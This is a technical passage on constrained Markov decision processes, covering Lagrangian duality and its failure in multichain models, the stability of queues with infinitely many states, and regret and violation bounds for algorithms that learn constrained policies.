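Let L\*(λ) be the highest Lagrangian of any policy at price λ. It is never below the best reward in the constrained problem, because a policy that meets the limit has a Lagrangian at least as high as its reward. Every price therefore gives an upper bound on that reward. The dual problem is to find the price with the lowest bound:

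minimise L\*(λ) over λ ≥ 0

The duality gap is the difference between this lowest bound and the best reward. Strong duality means that the gap is zero.

For any fixed multiplier λ, some deterministic policy is optimal, so the planner only has to compare finitely many policies. Each policy's Lagrangian is a straight line as a function of λ, with slope b − C(π), and L\* is the highest of these lines at each λ. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) proves the equivalent result for a cost-minimising model in which some deterministic policies have several recurrent classes.

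### Model A at different prices

With the 25% limit, the Lagrangians of model A's two deterministic policies are

never cross: 1 + 0.25λ

always cross: 2 − (5/12)λ

| Price λ | Never cross | Always cross | Best policy at this price | Its share in Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Always cross | 66.7% |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.58 | Always cross | 66.7% |
| 1.5 | 1.375 | 1.375 | Tie | Anything from 0% to 66.7% |
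| 2 | 1.5 | 1.17 | Never cross | 0% |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.75 | Never cross | 0% |

The lowest value of L\* is 1.375, reached when the multiplier is 1.5. This value equals the best reward from the linear program, so strong duality holds. The multiplier also equals the slope found earlier, which is the rate at which the best reward rises as the limit is loosened slightly.

But the penalty alone does not determine the right policy. At a penalty of 1.49, the best policy is to cross at every chance, which breaks the limit, and at 1.51 it is never to cross, which leaves the whole allowance unused. At exactly 1.5, every policy scores 1.375, because each unit of time in Restricted adds 1.5 to the reward and incurs 1.5 in penalties. The right policy is to cross with probability 1/6, but maximising the penalised reward does not single it out from the others.

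The planner has to use the constraint to find the optimal policy. Under strong duality, a policy is optimal if it maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, satisfies the constraint and, when the multiplier is positive, reaches the limit exactly. In model A, only a crossing probability of 1/6 meets the last condition. The same policy also follows from the slopes of the two lines, which are ¼ for "never cross" and −5/12 for "always cross". Their weighted average is zero when the weights are ⅝ and ⅜ respectively, and these are the weights in the solution of the linear program.

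A fixed penalty works better for an outright ban. If the robot may spend no time in Restricted, any penalty above 1.5 gives the right policy, "never cross". In a finite model, a high enough penalty always enforces a ban that some policy can meet, but it may have to be very large. For example, if a policy earns one extra unit of reward per step and enters a forbidden state once in a million steps, the penalty for each visit has to exceed a million.

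### What the Slater condition adds

The Slater condition requires that some policy meet every limit with room to spare. In model A, never crossing leaves a slack of 0.25.

The slack limits how high the best price λ\* can be. Under strong duality, the best reward v equals L\*(λ\*), which is at least the Lagrangian of the policy with slack. Therefore

v ≥ g(safe policy) + λ\* · slack, or λ\* ≤ (v − g(safe policy)) / slack

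For model A, the bound is (1.375 − 1) / 0.25 = 1.5, which equals the optimal multiplier. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal multiplier is at most 1/slack. Yu and colleagues use this bound to cap the multiplier in their learning algorithm for weakly communicating models.

If no policy satisfies the constraint with slack, the optimal multipliers may have no upper bound. For example, if the robot may spend no time in Restricted, every multiplier of 1.5 or more solves the dual problem.

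### Problems that no fixed weighting solves

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ties like the one in model A are common. Their example is an agent that monitors two regions, R₁ and R₂, with a state R₀ between them. From R₀ it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible in R₀. The best policy chooses between the two actions with equal probability in every state, which gives each state a third of the time.

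Suppose the designer instead pays the agent 1 for each step in R₀, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂:

- If λ₁ and λ₂ are both below 1, the agent returns to R₀ at every chance and spends half its time there, so at least one region gets too little.
- If λ₁ is above 1 and above λ₂, the agent stays in R₁ for ever. The same is true of R₂ with the weights reversed.
- If both are 1, every state pays the same and every policy is optimal.

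Only the last choice of weights includes the right policy among its best policies, and it includes all the wrong ones too.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also give a general reason to expect ties between policies that maximise the Lagrangian. If strong duality holds, any optimal policy for the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier. Some deterministic policy also maximises it, so at least two policies must tie whenever the constrained problem requires randomisation. If only one policy maximises the Lagrangian and the constrained problem has an optimal policy, that one policy is optimal for the constrained problem, and a fixed penalty is enough.

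### Letting the price change during the run

Their remedy is to add the multiplier to the state. In training, the agent learns a policy π(a | s, λ) that maximises the penalised reward for every price it may face. During the run it divides time into periods of equal length, called epochs, and updates the price after each one. For a limit b on a cost, the update is

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (average cost in the epoch − b))

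where η is a step size. The price goes up after an epoch above the limit and down after one below it. Apart from the floor at zero, the multiplier is thus a running record of how far the agent has exceeded its allowance so far.

In model A with η = 0.12 and long epochs, an epoch of always crossing raises the multiplier by 0.12 · 5/12 = 0.05, and an epoch of never crossing lowers it by 0.12 · ¼ = 0.03. Near 1.5 the robot keeps switching between the two policies. For the multiplier to stay level on average, the robot must spend three epochs out of eight always crossing and the other five never crossing. Its average share in Restricted is then ⅜ · ⅔ = ¼ and its average reward is ⅜ · 2 + ⅝ · 1 = 1.375. These averages match the constrained optimum exactly, although neither policy achieves them on its own.

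If the multiplier starts at zero, the robot always crosses for the first 30 epochs. The excess crossings affect the average share less as the run gets longer, but they still add one percentage point after 1,250 epochs. Starting the multiplier near its best value would avoid most of this excess.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent meets every limit in the long run with probability one. Its expected average reward is within η · B² / 2 of the best possible, where B bounds the difference between a single step's cost and the limit. They assume the Slater condition and that each epoch's average is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average. In a simulation, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

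The guarantee applies to the whole run, so the designer cannot stop the updates and keep the latest policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues mention averaging the policies from all the epochs instead. As with the linear program for model A, the designer then has to average the shares of time, not the action probabilities.

In their own method, Yu and colleagues add the accumulated violation, rather than the multiplier, to the state. The penalty for further violations is zero while the agent is within its allowance, then rises in proportion to the accumulated violation until it reaches a fixed maximum. The reward function on the enlarged state therefore stays the same during learning, whereas a changing multiplier keeps altering the agent's problem. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) also tracks the cost so far, and penalises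 a run when it violates its constraint rather than penalising the expected cost.

Another remedy is to regularise the dual problem by adding small terms that make it smoother. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows that the resulting solution misses each limit by μ times that limit's multiplier, where μ is the weight of the added term. If the limit is on a share of time, a multiplier of 1.5 and μ = 0.001 would make the agent miss it by 0.15 percentage points.

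### Where strong duality holds

In a unichain model, the constrained problem is equivalent to a linear program, so strong duality follows from the duality theorem for linear programs. Yu and colleagues credit this result to Altman's book. For discounted limits, the same argument works in every finite model because the discounted linear program is always exact.

In a weakly communicating model, stationary policies may miss part of the boundary of the polytope formed by the solutions of the balance equations. In *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, published in May 2026, Yu and colleagues nevertheless prove strong duality over stationary policies for one limit, provided some stationary policy meets it. Their argument has three steps:

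1. Stationary policies achieve every point in the relative interior of the polytope and every corner. They can therefore come as close as desired to the best reward in the linear program, even if they cannot attain it.
2. The linear program satisfies strong duality. Its best reward equals the minimum, over all prices, of the highest Lagrangian in the polytope.
3. At a fixed price the Lagrangian is a linear function of the shares, so it reaches its highest value at a corner. Stationary policies achieve the corners, so this value is L\*(λ).

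The missing boundary points therefore make no difference to either side of the equation.

The proof that stationary policies achieve the corners of the polytope uses policies with occupation measures in its interior. Each corner is the unique best point for some reward function, and these interior policies can come arbitrarily close to the corner's reward. Without constraints, some deterministic policy attains the highest reward that stationary policies can approach, so it attains the corner's reward. Since no other point of the polytope gives that much reward, the policy's occupation measure must be the corner.

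In model B, two of the deterministic policies determine the best price:

never cross: 1 + 0.25λ

cross once, then remain: 3 − 0.75λ

The lines meet at λ = 2 with a value of 1.5, the reward that stationary policies can approach but not attain. A multiplier helps even less here than in model A. At λ = 2, a policy that keeps crossing at a small frequency d has a Lagrangian of 1.5 − d, below the 1.5 of both deterministic policies, so the near-optimal policies are not among those that tie.

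Yu and colleagues do not need the Slater condition for this theorem, but some condition of this kind is necessary when there are several limits. If the robot in model B must also have a long-run crossing frequency of zero, the best stationary policy from Open earns only 1. The dual value is still 1.5, because both policies above have a long-run crossing frequency of zero, so a penalty on crossings does not change their scores. The Slater condition fails here because no policy can have a crossing frequency below zero.

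If some stationary policy meets all the limits with slack, an interior point close to its occupation measure does too, and the planner can average that point with the program's best solution as before.

### The gap in model C

Yu and colleagues call strong duality over stationary policies "unclear" for multichain models in general, because their argument needs a stationary policy with a single recurrent class that contains every state the agent could keep visiting. A calculation for model C shows that strong duality over stationary policies can fail.

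From Open, the best stationary policy within the 25% limit is "never cross", which earns 1. The Lagrangians are the same as in model B, except that any positive crossing probability now leads to Restricted for good:

never cross: 1 + 0.25λ

any positive crossing probability: 3 − 0.75λ

The dual value is therefore 1.5 at a multiplier of 2, and the duality gap is 0.5. The Slater condition holds, since never crossing leaves a slack of 0.25, but the first step of the three-step argument fails. The polytope for model C is a line segment between "all the time in Open" and "all the time in Restricted", and stationary policies starting from Open achieve only the two endpoints.

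Policies that change with time close the gap, because the gamble of crossing at the first step with probability ¼, and otherwise never, earns 1.5. Allowing such policies does not raise the dual value. If the robot crosses at the first step with probability w instead, the Lagrangian

1 + 2w + λ · (¼ − w)

is linear in w and is highest at w = 0 or w = 1, the two outcomes that stationary policies already achieve.

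The same reasoning applies to every finite model with limits on expected averages. The dual value depends only on the deterministic policies. Derman's result on mixtures implies that minimising over the multipliers gives the best reward any policy can earn within the limits, including policies with memory. The duality gap for stationary policies therefore equals the reward the designer gives up by insisting on a stationary policy. Ross and Varadarajan had already observed that nearly optimal stationary policies need not exist under such limits, which implies that the gap can be positive.

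| Policies and model | Does strong duality hold? | Example: best reward, dual value |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary, unichain | Yes | Model A: 1.375, 1.375 |
| Stationary, weakly communicating, one limit | Yes, though perhaps no policy attains the value | Model B: just under 1.5, 1.5 |
| Stationary, weakly communicating, several limits | Yes under the Slater condition, otherwise it can fail | Model B with no long-run crossings: 1, 1.5 |
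| Stationary, not weakly communicating | It can fail even under the Slater condition | Model C: 1, 1.5 |
| With memory, any finite model | Yes | Model C: 1.5, 1.5 |

Every entry assumes that some policy of the stated kind meets the limits. A finite dual value does not guarantee that such a policy exists. If the robot in model C must spend between 10% and 25% of its time in Restricted, the dual value is still 1.5, but no stationary policy meets the limits.

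Calvo-Fullana and colleagues state that strong duality holds for average rewards without any condition on recurrent classes, citing 2019 work by Paternain and colleagues. Their policies depend only on the current state, so model C is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. Their monitoring example is unaffected because the agent can get from any of the example's three states to any other.

Strong duality can also fail when the transition probabilities are uncertain. In a robust model, the limit must hold for the worst case among several possible sets of probabilities. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) states that strong duality is not guaranteed in this setting, even though it assumes that all states form a single recurrent class under every policy. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning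 without Strong Duality* (2025) develops a method for discounted robust models that does not rely on strong duality.

Adjusting the multiplier during the run is dangerous in model C. If the multiplier starts at zero, the robot crosses in the first epoch. With η = 0.12, the multiplier then rises by 0.09 per epoch, but no value can bring the robot back. If the multiplier starts at 3, the robot stays in Open and leaves its allowance unused, so the multiplier falls by 0.03 per epoch. After 34 epochs it is below 2 and the robot crosses.

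The assumption of unbiased epochs rules out this case. Once the robot has crossed, it spends 100% of any epoch under "never cross" in Restricted, whereas the same policy started from Open has a long-run Restricted share of 0%. Changing the length of the epochs does not help, because crossing is permanent. A fixed penalty of 3 keeps the robot in Open forever, which is the best a stationary policy can do within the limit.

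## Models with infinitely many states

All the models so far have had a finite number of states. In queueing and inventory problems, the number of waiting customers or unfilled orders often has no natural maximum. A modeller can impose a cap, but the cap may hide instability that the model should reveal. A queue with room for N customers is stable however fast they arrive, because it turns the excess away, but the same queue without the cap may grow without limit.

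*A Constrained Optimization Problem for a Processor Sharing Queue* (de Waal, 1993) models a telephone exchange processor that handles call requests and operator tasks, with a separate cap on the number of each. If both caps are finite, the loads (arrival rate divided by service rate) can be any size. Without caps, the model has infinitely many states, and the two loads must add up to less than one.

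### Shares that do not add up to one

Altman and Shwartz (1991), in *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies*, give a simple example in which the long-run share of time spent in each state gives the wrong average cost. A process starts in state 0 and moves up one state at every step, and each step costs 1. It visits each state only once, so every state has a long-run share of 0, and the shares add up to 0 instead of 1. Weighting the costs by these shares gives an average cost of 0, although the true average is 1. Limits on the share of time spent in a fixed finite set of states are also meaningless here, because the process meets all of them, however large the set and however strict the limit.

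This process has no recurrent class, so the unichain condition excludes it. But some unichain models also have policies under which the long-run share of time spent in each state is zero. One example is a queue in which, at each step, either a customer arrives or the server completes a service, with probability ½ each. (If the queue is empty, a completion changes nothing.) The controller decides whether to admit each arrival. Every deterministic policy has exactly one recurrent class, so the model is unichain. If the controller admits everyone, the queue is certain to empty again and again, but the expected time between these occasions is infinite. After n steps the expected length is about 0.8√n, and the long-run share of time spent at each length is zero.

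Suppose a manager wants to maximise throughput, measured as a fraction of the service rate, while keeping the time with 10 to 100 customers present to at most 5%. The manager assumes that longer queues will not occur. A sensible policy admits everyone up to length 8, about half the arrivals at length 9 and nobody at length 10, for a throughput of 0.905. Admitting everyone gives a throughput of 1 and also meets the limit, because the queue spends almost all its time above 100.

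Altman and Shwartz therefore require the recurrent class to be positive recurrent under every stationary policy, meaning that the expected time between visits to a state is finite. However, they cite an example by Fisher and Ross in which every stationary policy meets this condition and each state has finitely many actions, but a policy that changes with time still escapes. If some stationary policies settle much further out than others, an agent can escape by following one for a while, then switching to another that settles further out, and continuing to switch indefinitely.

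Altman and Shwartz prove that, in such models, the long-run shares of any policy equal those of some stationary policy multiplied by a number δ between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.6, the agent spends 40% of its time in states that keep getting higher.

An agent can also drift off to infinity through its actions, even if it stays in one state. In another example from the same source, the only state has actions a = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and action a costs 1 + 1/a. An agent that takes action t at step t has a long-run average cost of 1, which no stationary policy can attain.

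### Tightness and Lyapunov functions

Tightness is the condition that directly rules out an escape. The occupation measures of a policy are tight if, for any ε > 0, a single finite set of states and actions accounts for at least 1 − ε of the agent's expected time, however long the run. The shares of time spent on each state and action then add up to one in the limit.

If every policy is tight and every stationary policy has a single positive recurrent class that it reaches in finite expected time, stationary policies can achieve every set of long-run shares that any policy can. If every stationary policy also keeps visiting all the states and costs have a lower bound, an optimal stationary policy exists whenever some policy can meet the limits. Altman and Shwartz also show that the planner can find a policy by solving the same linear program as in the finite unichain case, but with infinitely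 many unknowns.

To prove tightness, a modeller can look for a Lyapunov function. This is a function V(s) ≥ 0, a kind of energy, that tends to fall when the agent is far out. Suppose that for every state and action

E[V(next state)] − V(s) ≤ b − f(s)

where b is a constant and f(s) ≥ 0 grows without bound as the agent moves outwards. Adding this up over n steps cancels all the V terms except the first and last, so

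average of f over the first n steps ≤ b + V(starting state) / n

No policy can escape, even one with memory, because f would then have an infinite average.

For example, suppose arrivals in the queue have probability 0.4 and completions 0.6. Take V(i) = i² for a queue of length i. If the controller admits arrivals, V changes by 1 − 0.4i on average when the queue is not empty, and by 0.4 when it is. If the controller refuses them, the average change is lower. The condition therefore holds with b = 1 and f(i) = 0.4i, so the long-run mean length is at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 under every policy. Admitting everyone gives a mean of 2. If both probabilities are 0.5, admitting arrivals to a nonempty queue raises V by 1 per step on average. The argument then fails, because the mean length grows without bound when everyone is admitted.

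Some stability conditions are too strict for queues. Altman and Shwartz list several from work by Hordijk, including one that requires the expected time to reach some finite set to stay below a fixed number from every starting state. A queue whose server handles one customer per step cannot satisfy this condition, because a line of a million customers takes almost a million steps to clear.

### Costs that make escape unprofitable

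A model may allow unstable policies as long as its costs make them unattractive. If the cost exceeds any given level in all but finitely many states, every policy with a finite average cost is tight. Altman and Shwartz show that only one cost has to grow in this way, either in the objective or in one of the limits. For example, a limit of 2.25 on mean queue length excludes unstable policies, because any policy that meets it has 225 or more customers present at most 1% of the time.

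A weaker condition, which Altman and Shwartz adapt from Borkar, also works for bounded costs. Outside a large enough finite set of states, each limited cost must be at least as high as its bound, or arbitrarily close to it, and the cost in the objective must be at least as high as that of some policy that meets the limits. An agent then gains nothing by escaping to those outer states. The manager's limit on queues of 10 to 100 customers violates this condition because the limited cost is zero for every length above 100. Limiting all queues of 10 or more would fix this.

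Costs that grow too fast cause a different problem. In an example by Altman and Shwartz, state 0 has no exit, and from every other state the process either drops to 0 or moves up by one, with probability ½ each. Each step spent in state y costs 2ʸ. A process that starts in state 1 has probability 1/2ⁿ of being in state n + 1 after n steps, where the cost is 2ⁿ⁺¹. These rare runs add 2 to the expected cost of every step. The long-run expected average is 3, although almost every run soon settles in state 0, where the cost is 1. To exclude such cases, Altman and Shwartz add conditions that keep the expected cost of the transient phase finite.

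Growing costs are also useful when the states form a continuum, such as the water level in a reservoir. Yu (2019), in *On Linear Programming for Constrained and Unconstrained Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes*, assumes "strictly unbounded" costs, which exceed any level outside a suitable bounded region, and a technical condition on the transition probabilities. These assumptions guarantee an optimal stationary policy and rule out the duality gap that infinite linear programs can otherwise have. But the optimization is over starting distributions as well as policies, so the agent may be unable to reach the optimal long-run pattern from its actual start, as in model C. Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre, in *The Linear Programming Approach*, warn that finding a policy that is optimal from every starting state takes much stronger assumptions.

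### A queue with a limit on its mean length

In the earlier example of a queue with equal arrival and service rates, the constraint might be a mean length of at most 2.25. A threshold policy admits arrivals only while the queue is shorter than some length L. The queue then spends an equal share of time, 1/(L + 1), at each length from 0 to L, so its mean length is L/2. The server is busy unless the queue is empty, so the throughput is L/(L + 1) of the service rate.

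| Longest queue allowed | Mean length | Throughput | Extra throughput per extra unit of mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.750 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.833 | 0.067 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.857 | 0.048 |

A threshold of 4 leaves some of the allowance unused, and a threshold of 5 breaks the limit. If the controller admits arrivals at length 4 with probability q, the shares of lengths 0 to 5 are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 : q, so the mean length is

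(10 + 5q) / (5 + q)

This equals 2.25 when q = 5/11. The queue is then empty for 11/60 of the time, and the throughput is 49/60, or about 0.817. Setting q = ½ would give a mean of 2.27, which is too high, even though 2.25 lies halfway between the two means. The controller could also admit five of every eleven arrivals at length 4 in a fixed pattern, since the long-run share of time spent at each length depends only on the proportion admitted.

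Several papers prove that a policy of this kind is optimal. *A Simple Problem of Flow Control I* uses Lagrange multipliers to prove it for a discrete-time queue with a bound on the mean length, and shows that the optimal policy meets the bound exactly. De Waal reports that Hordijk and Spieksma (1989), in *Constrained admission control to a queueing system*, proved under rather general assumptions that the optimal policy randomises in exactly one state. "At most one" would be more accurate, because the controller does not need to randomise when the limit is exactly 2 or 2.5. Sennott (1993), in *Constrained Average Cost Markov Decision Chains*, similarly shows that the optimal policy for minimising operating costs under a limit on average holding costs mixes two stationary policies that differ in at most one state.

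Altman and Shwartz's general theorem does not cover the queue with equal rates, because admitting everyone is a stationary policy without a positive recurrent class. But a short argument proves optimality directly. Let x(i) be the long-run share of time at length i. The queue grows from i to i + 1 on at most half of the steps it spends at i, and shrinks from i + 1 to i on half of the steps it spends at i + 1. These two flows balance, so under any policy

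x(i + 1) ≤ x(i)

No length can therefore have a larger share than x(0), the share of time the queue is empty. For a given x(0), the mean length is lowest if the shortest lengths all have this maximum share. With x(0) = 11/60, lengths 0 to 4 take up 55/60 of the time and length 5 takes up the remaining 5/60. The mean is then

(11/60) · (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4) + (5/60) · 5 = 2.25

A higher throughput would require a smaller x(0), so the queue would be longer more of the time and the mean would rise above 2.25. So no policy that meets the limit, even one with memory, can have a throughput above 49/60. The same inequality shows that 0.905 is the best throughput if 10 or more customers may be present at most 5% of the time.

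The controller should mix neighbouring thresholds because each increase in the threshold adds less throughput per unit of mean length than the one before, as the last column of the table shows. Niño-Mora (1998), in *On the throughput-WIP trade-off in queueing systems*, proves that under such diminishing returns and some further conditions, the best trade-off between throughput and mean length consists of straight lines between neighbouring threshold policies. The line from threshold 4 to threshold 5 has a slope of 1/15, which is the Lagrange multiplier for the limit of 2.25. Niño-Mora shows that these conditions hold for queues in which the maximum arrival rate never rises with the length and each extra customer raises the maximum service rate by less and less, or not at all. Constant rates satisfy both requirements.

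### When a finite model is good enough

A planner cannot expect to find an exact solution to a linear program with infinitely many unknowns, so the usual approach is to truncate the model at some state N, solve the finite version and repeat with a larger N. For the queue with a limit of 2.25, truncating at 4 gives a throughput of 0.80, and truncating at 5 or above gives the exact answer, because the queue never exceeds 5 under the best policy.

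In most models the cut causes some error, which is small if the agent rarely goes beyond N. For example, in the queue with an arrival probability of 0.4 and a completion probability of 0.6, the length exceeds 20 only about 0.02% of the time, even if the controller admits everyone. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* gives two approximation schemes and proves that the best values and the policies converge for both average and discounted costs.

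Without tightness, the finite models can be misleading. For example, a process that moves up one state at every step spends 50% of its time in even-numbered states, so it breaks a limit of 25% on that time. In a model cut off at N, the process reaches N and stays there, so the share is 100% if N is even and 0% if N is odd. The answer therefore alternates between "infeasible" and "feasible" however large N becomes.

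Sometimes the values converge but the policies are useless. Suppose the arrival and service rates are equal, the manager limits the time spent with 10 to 100 customers in the queue, and the planner truncates the model at 10,000 customers. Admitting everyone until the queue is full then gives a throughput of 0.9999 and keeps the queue in the restricted range only 0.9% of the time, but the mean queue length is 5,000. Raising the cutoff brings the throughput closer to 1 and makes the queue longer. A planner should therefore check how much time the computed policy spends near the cutoff. If that share does not shrink as the cutoff rises, the answer depends on the cutoff.

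A finite model's policy may also break the limit in the original model. In *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Saldi (2018) points out that earlier work on several methods proved that the best value converges but did not show that the policies were feasible. Saldi's method divides a continuous range of states into ever smaller cells and produces feasible, nearly optimal policies. It requires the Slater condition, which helps because a policy exactly at the limit in the finite model may be slightly over it in the original. For average costs, it also requires stability conditions. The range of states must be bounded (strictly, compact), so the method suits a reservoir with a maximum level but not a queue of unlimited length.

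Sometimes the infinite model is easier to solve than a large finite one. Altman and Shwartz consider a server that divides its time among K queues of unlimited length, under limits on weighted sums of their mean lengths. If the total load is below one, the best policy switches between fixed priority orders, for example each time all the queues are empty. There are K! such orders, so with three queues the planner only needs to solve a linear program with six unknowns. For queues with large but finite buffers, *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* reverses the usual procedure by using the optimal policy for the infinite model to construct a nearly optimal one for the finite model.

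## Learning a constrained policy when the model is unknown

All the methods so far need the transition probabilities. Suppose the robot knows the rewards, the costs and its limit, but not where each action leads. It has to find out by acting, and in the meantime it may earn less than it could and spend too much time in the Restricted area. Researchers study how quickly these two losses grow, and the answer depends on which of the earlier classes the model belongs to.

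### Regret and cumulative violation

Write g\* for the best long-run average reward within the limit. After T steps, the two losses are

Regret(T) = Σ (g\* − r(Sₜ, Aₜ)) and Violation(T) = Σ (c(Sₜ, Aₜ) − b), summed over t = 1, …, T

If regret and violation both grow more slowly than T, the average reward approaches g\* and the average cost approaches b or stays below it. A violation of √T puts the average cost 1/√T over the limit. Ignoring constant factors, that is 0.1 percentage points after a million steps, compared with 1 point for T^(2/3) and 3.2 points for T^(3/4).

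In general, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T. After n tries of an action, the error in its estimated probabilities is about 1/√n, so the errors over those tries add up to about 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, which is roughly 2√n.

The usual definition of violation lets slack at one time cancel an excess at another. If the robot spends its first 2,500 steps in the Restricted area and the next 7,500 in the Open area, its violation rises to 1,875 and then falls back to zero. Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal (2022), in *Regret Guarantees for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Long-Term Average Constraints*, count a negative total as zero, but only after adding up all the steps, so slack can still cancel an excess within a run.

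Cancellation is harmless if only the average over the whole run matters, but it is more of a problem if the designer wants to stop learning and keep the latest policy. In the earlier example with a changing multiplier, the robot in model A always crossed in three epochs out of eight and never crossed in the others. Its total violation stays small. But if each epoch's excess counted and the other epochs could not offset it, the violation would keep growing by an average of ⅜ · 5/12, or about 0.16, per step.

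### Ergodic models and the primal-dual update

Learning is easiest in an ergodic model, because the agent keeps visiting every state whatever policy it follows. How long learning takes depends on the hitting time, which is one divided by the smallest long-run share of time that any state has under any policy. In model A the hitting time is infinite, because Restricted has a share of zero if the robot never crosses. If "stay" took the robot into Restricted by accident 1% of the time, the model would be ergodic and the hitting time would be 51. With an accident rate of one in a million, the hitting time would be about 500,000.

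Chen, Jain and Luo (2022), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints*, give an algorithm for ergodic models with regret of order √T and a violation that stays below a constant. It is a primal-dual method, which means that it adjusts the policy and the Lagrange multiplier in turn. Each episode has four steps:

1. Follow the current policy for a fixed number of steps.
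2. Estimate how good each action is in each state when every unit of cost carries the current price.
3. In each state, shift some probability towards the actions with the higher estimates, but keep every action's probability at 1/T or more.
4. Update the multiplier.

The update in the last step is

new λ = min(cap, max(0, λ + average cost in the episode + ε − b))

The penalty per unit of cost is λ divided by a fixed scaling parameter. The average leaves out the start of the episode so that the initial state has little influence. The algorithm aims below the limit by a small margin ε, which allows the violation to stay constant while the regret grows.

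The main innovation is in the second step. Earlier algorithms solved the planning problem for an optimistic estimate of the model. An estimated model may not be ergodic even if the true one is, and nobody had found a good bound on its bias span, which measures how much the starting state matters. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, used the optimistic approach and obtained only T^(2/3) for both quantities. Chen and colleagues instead average the constraint-adjusted reward collected in the stretches of the run that follow visits to a state. These estimates stay moderate in size, so the policy changes gradually. The designer has to know the hitting time and the mixing time (how quickly the starting state stops mattering) in advance, because the length of an episode depends on both.

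Agarwal and colleagues use posterior sampling. Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible models, draws one model from it, solves the unichain linear program for that model and follows the resulting policy. It draws a new model whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. If no policy meets the limit in the drawn model, the agent ignores the limit until the next draw. Regret and violation are both of order √T.

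Chen and colleagues wrote that two 2021 papers by Agarwal and co-authors about average limits appeared to contain an error, again in how they control a bias span. In a September 2026 survey of results, Yu and colleagues nevertheless include the versions published in 2022, and describe the posterior-sampling bounds as averages over the distribution of possible models.

Wei, Liu and Ying (2022), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, do not estimate the transition probabilities. Their algorithm learns the value of each action directly, for a discounted version of the problem, and uses a "virtual queue" of accumulated violations as the multiplier. They prove regret of order T^(5/6) and zero violation, meaning that the expected total violation is not positive. Amounts below the limit offset amounts above it in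 this total, so the robot may still exceed its limit for long periods.

To achieve zero violation, the algorithm aims for a limit that is stricter than the real one by an amount proportional to T^(−1/6). The lost reward per step is also proportional to this amount, so the total loss over a run of T steps is proportional to T^(5/6). The guarantee requires a run long enough for the stricter limit to be achievable. For a model with two states, two actions and a slack of 0.25, the stated condition requires more than 10²⁰ steps, which would take over 3,000 years at a billion steps per second. The result shows that zero violation is possible in principle, but the guarantee does not cover runs of practical length.

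This result covers only ergodic models, because Wei and colleagues assume that every stationary policy produces an irreducible and aperiodic chain. Satheesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Regret Analysis of Unichain Average Reward Constrained MDPs with General Parameterization*, incorrectly list it as a result for weakly communicating models.

### Policies with parameters, including neural networks

A table of action probabilities is impractical when there are very many states, so designers often define the policy by a formula with adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. Satheesh and Aggarwal analyse a primal-dual algorithm for such policies in unichain models. Each round moves θ in the direction that most improves the reward adjusted by the Lagrange multiplier, then raises or lowers the multiplier.

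In a unichain model, the agent may start a round in a transient state of its new policy, and data from there would bias the estimates. The agent therefore follows the new policy for a while before collecting data. An earlier algorithm for unconstrained models waited about √T steps in a run of T steps. With constraints, the Lagrange multiplier must be updated so often that waits this long would add up to more than T steps. Satheesh and Aggarwal prove that a wait proportional to log T is enough.

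They also save data with a multi-level Monte Carlo estimate, for which the agent usually records only a few steps but occasionally many. The agent draws a whole number Q that equals 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼ and so on. It then takes the estimate from a single step and adds 2^Q times the difference between the average over 2^Q steps and the average over half as many. The factor 2^Q cancels the probability of drawing Q, so on average the single-step estimate and the differences add up to the estimate from the longest recording allowed.

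Regret and violation both have the form

T · (approximation error) + constant · √T

The first term arises because the formulas for the policy and for the value of each state may not be flexible enough to represent the right answers. If the approximation error is 0.01, this term overtakes √T after 10,000 steps, and more data do not reduce the error. The error can be close to zero for a large network, but a designer cannot easily check whether it is. The violation bound also has a narrower meaning than usual, because it adds up the long-run average costs of the policies the agent tries rather than the costs it actually incurs.

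The algorithm in *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (2025) had already achieved a √T rate for parametrised policies, again apart from approximation error, but only in ergodic models. The 2026 result also covers models such as model A, where the robot may stop visiting some states.

The neural-network methods in common use have weaker guarantees. The guarantee on each update in constrained policy optimization (CPO) holds only if the estimates behind it are accurate. Lagrangian methods add a changing multiplier to a standard learning algorithm. Wei and colleagues note that such methods have worked in practice but lack an analysis of regret and constraint violation.

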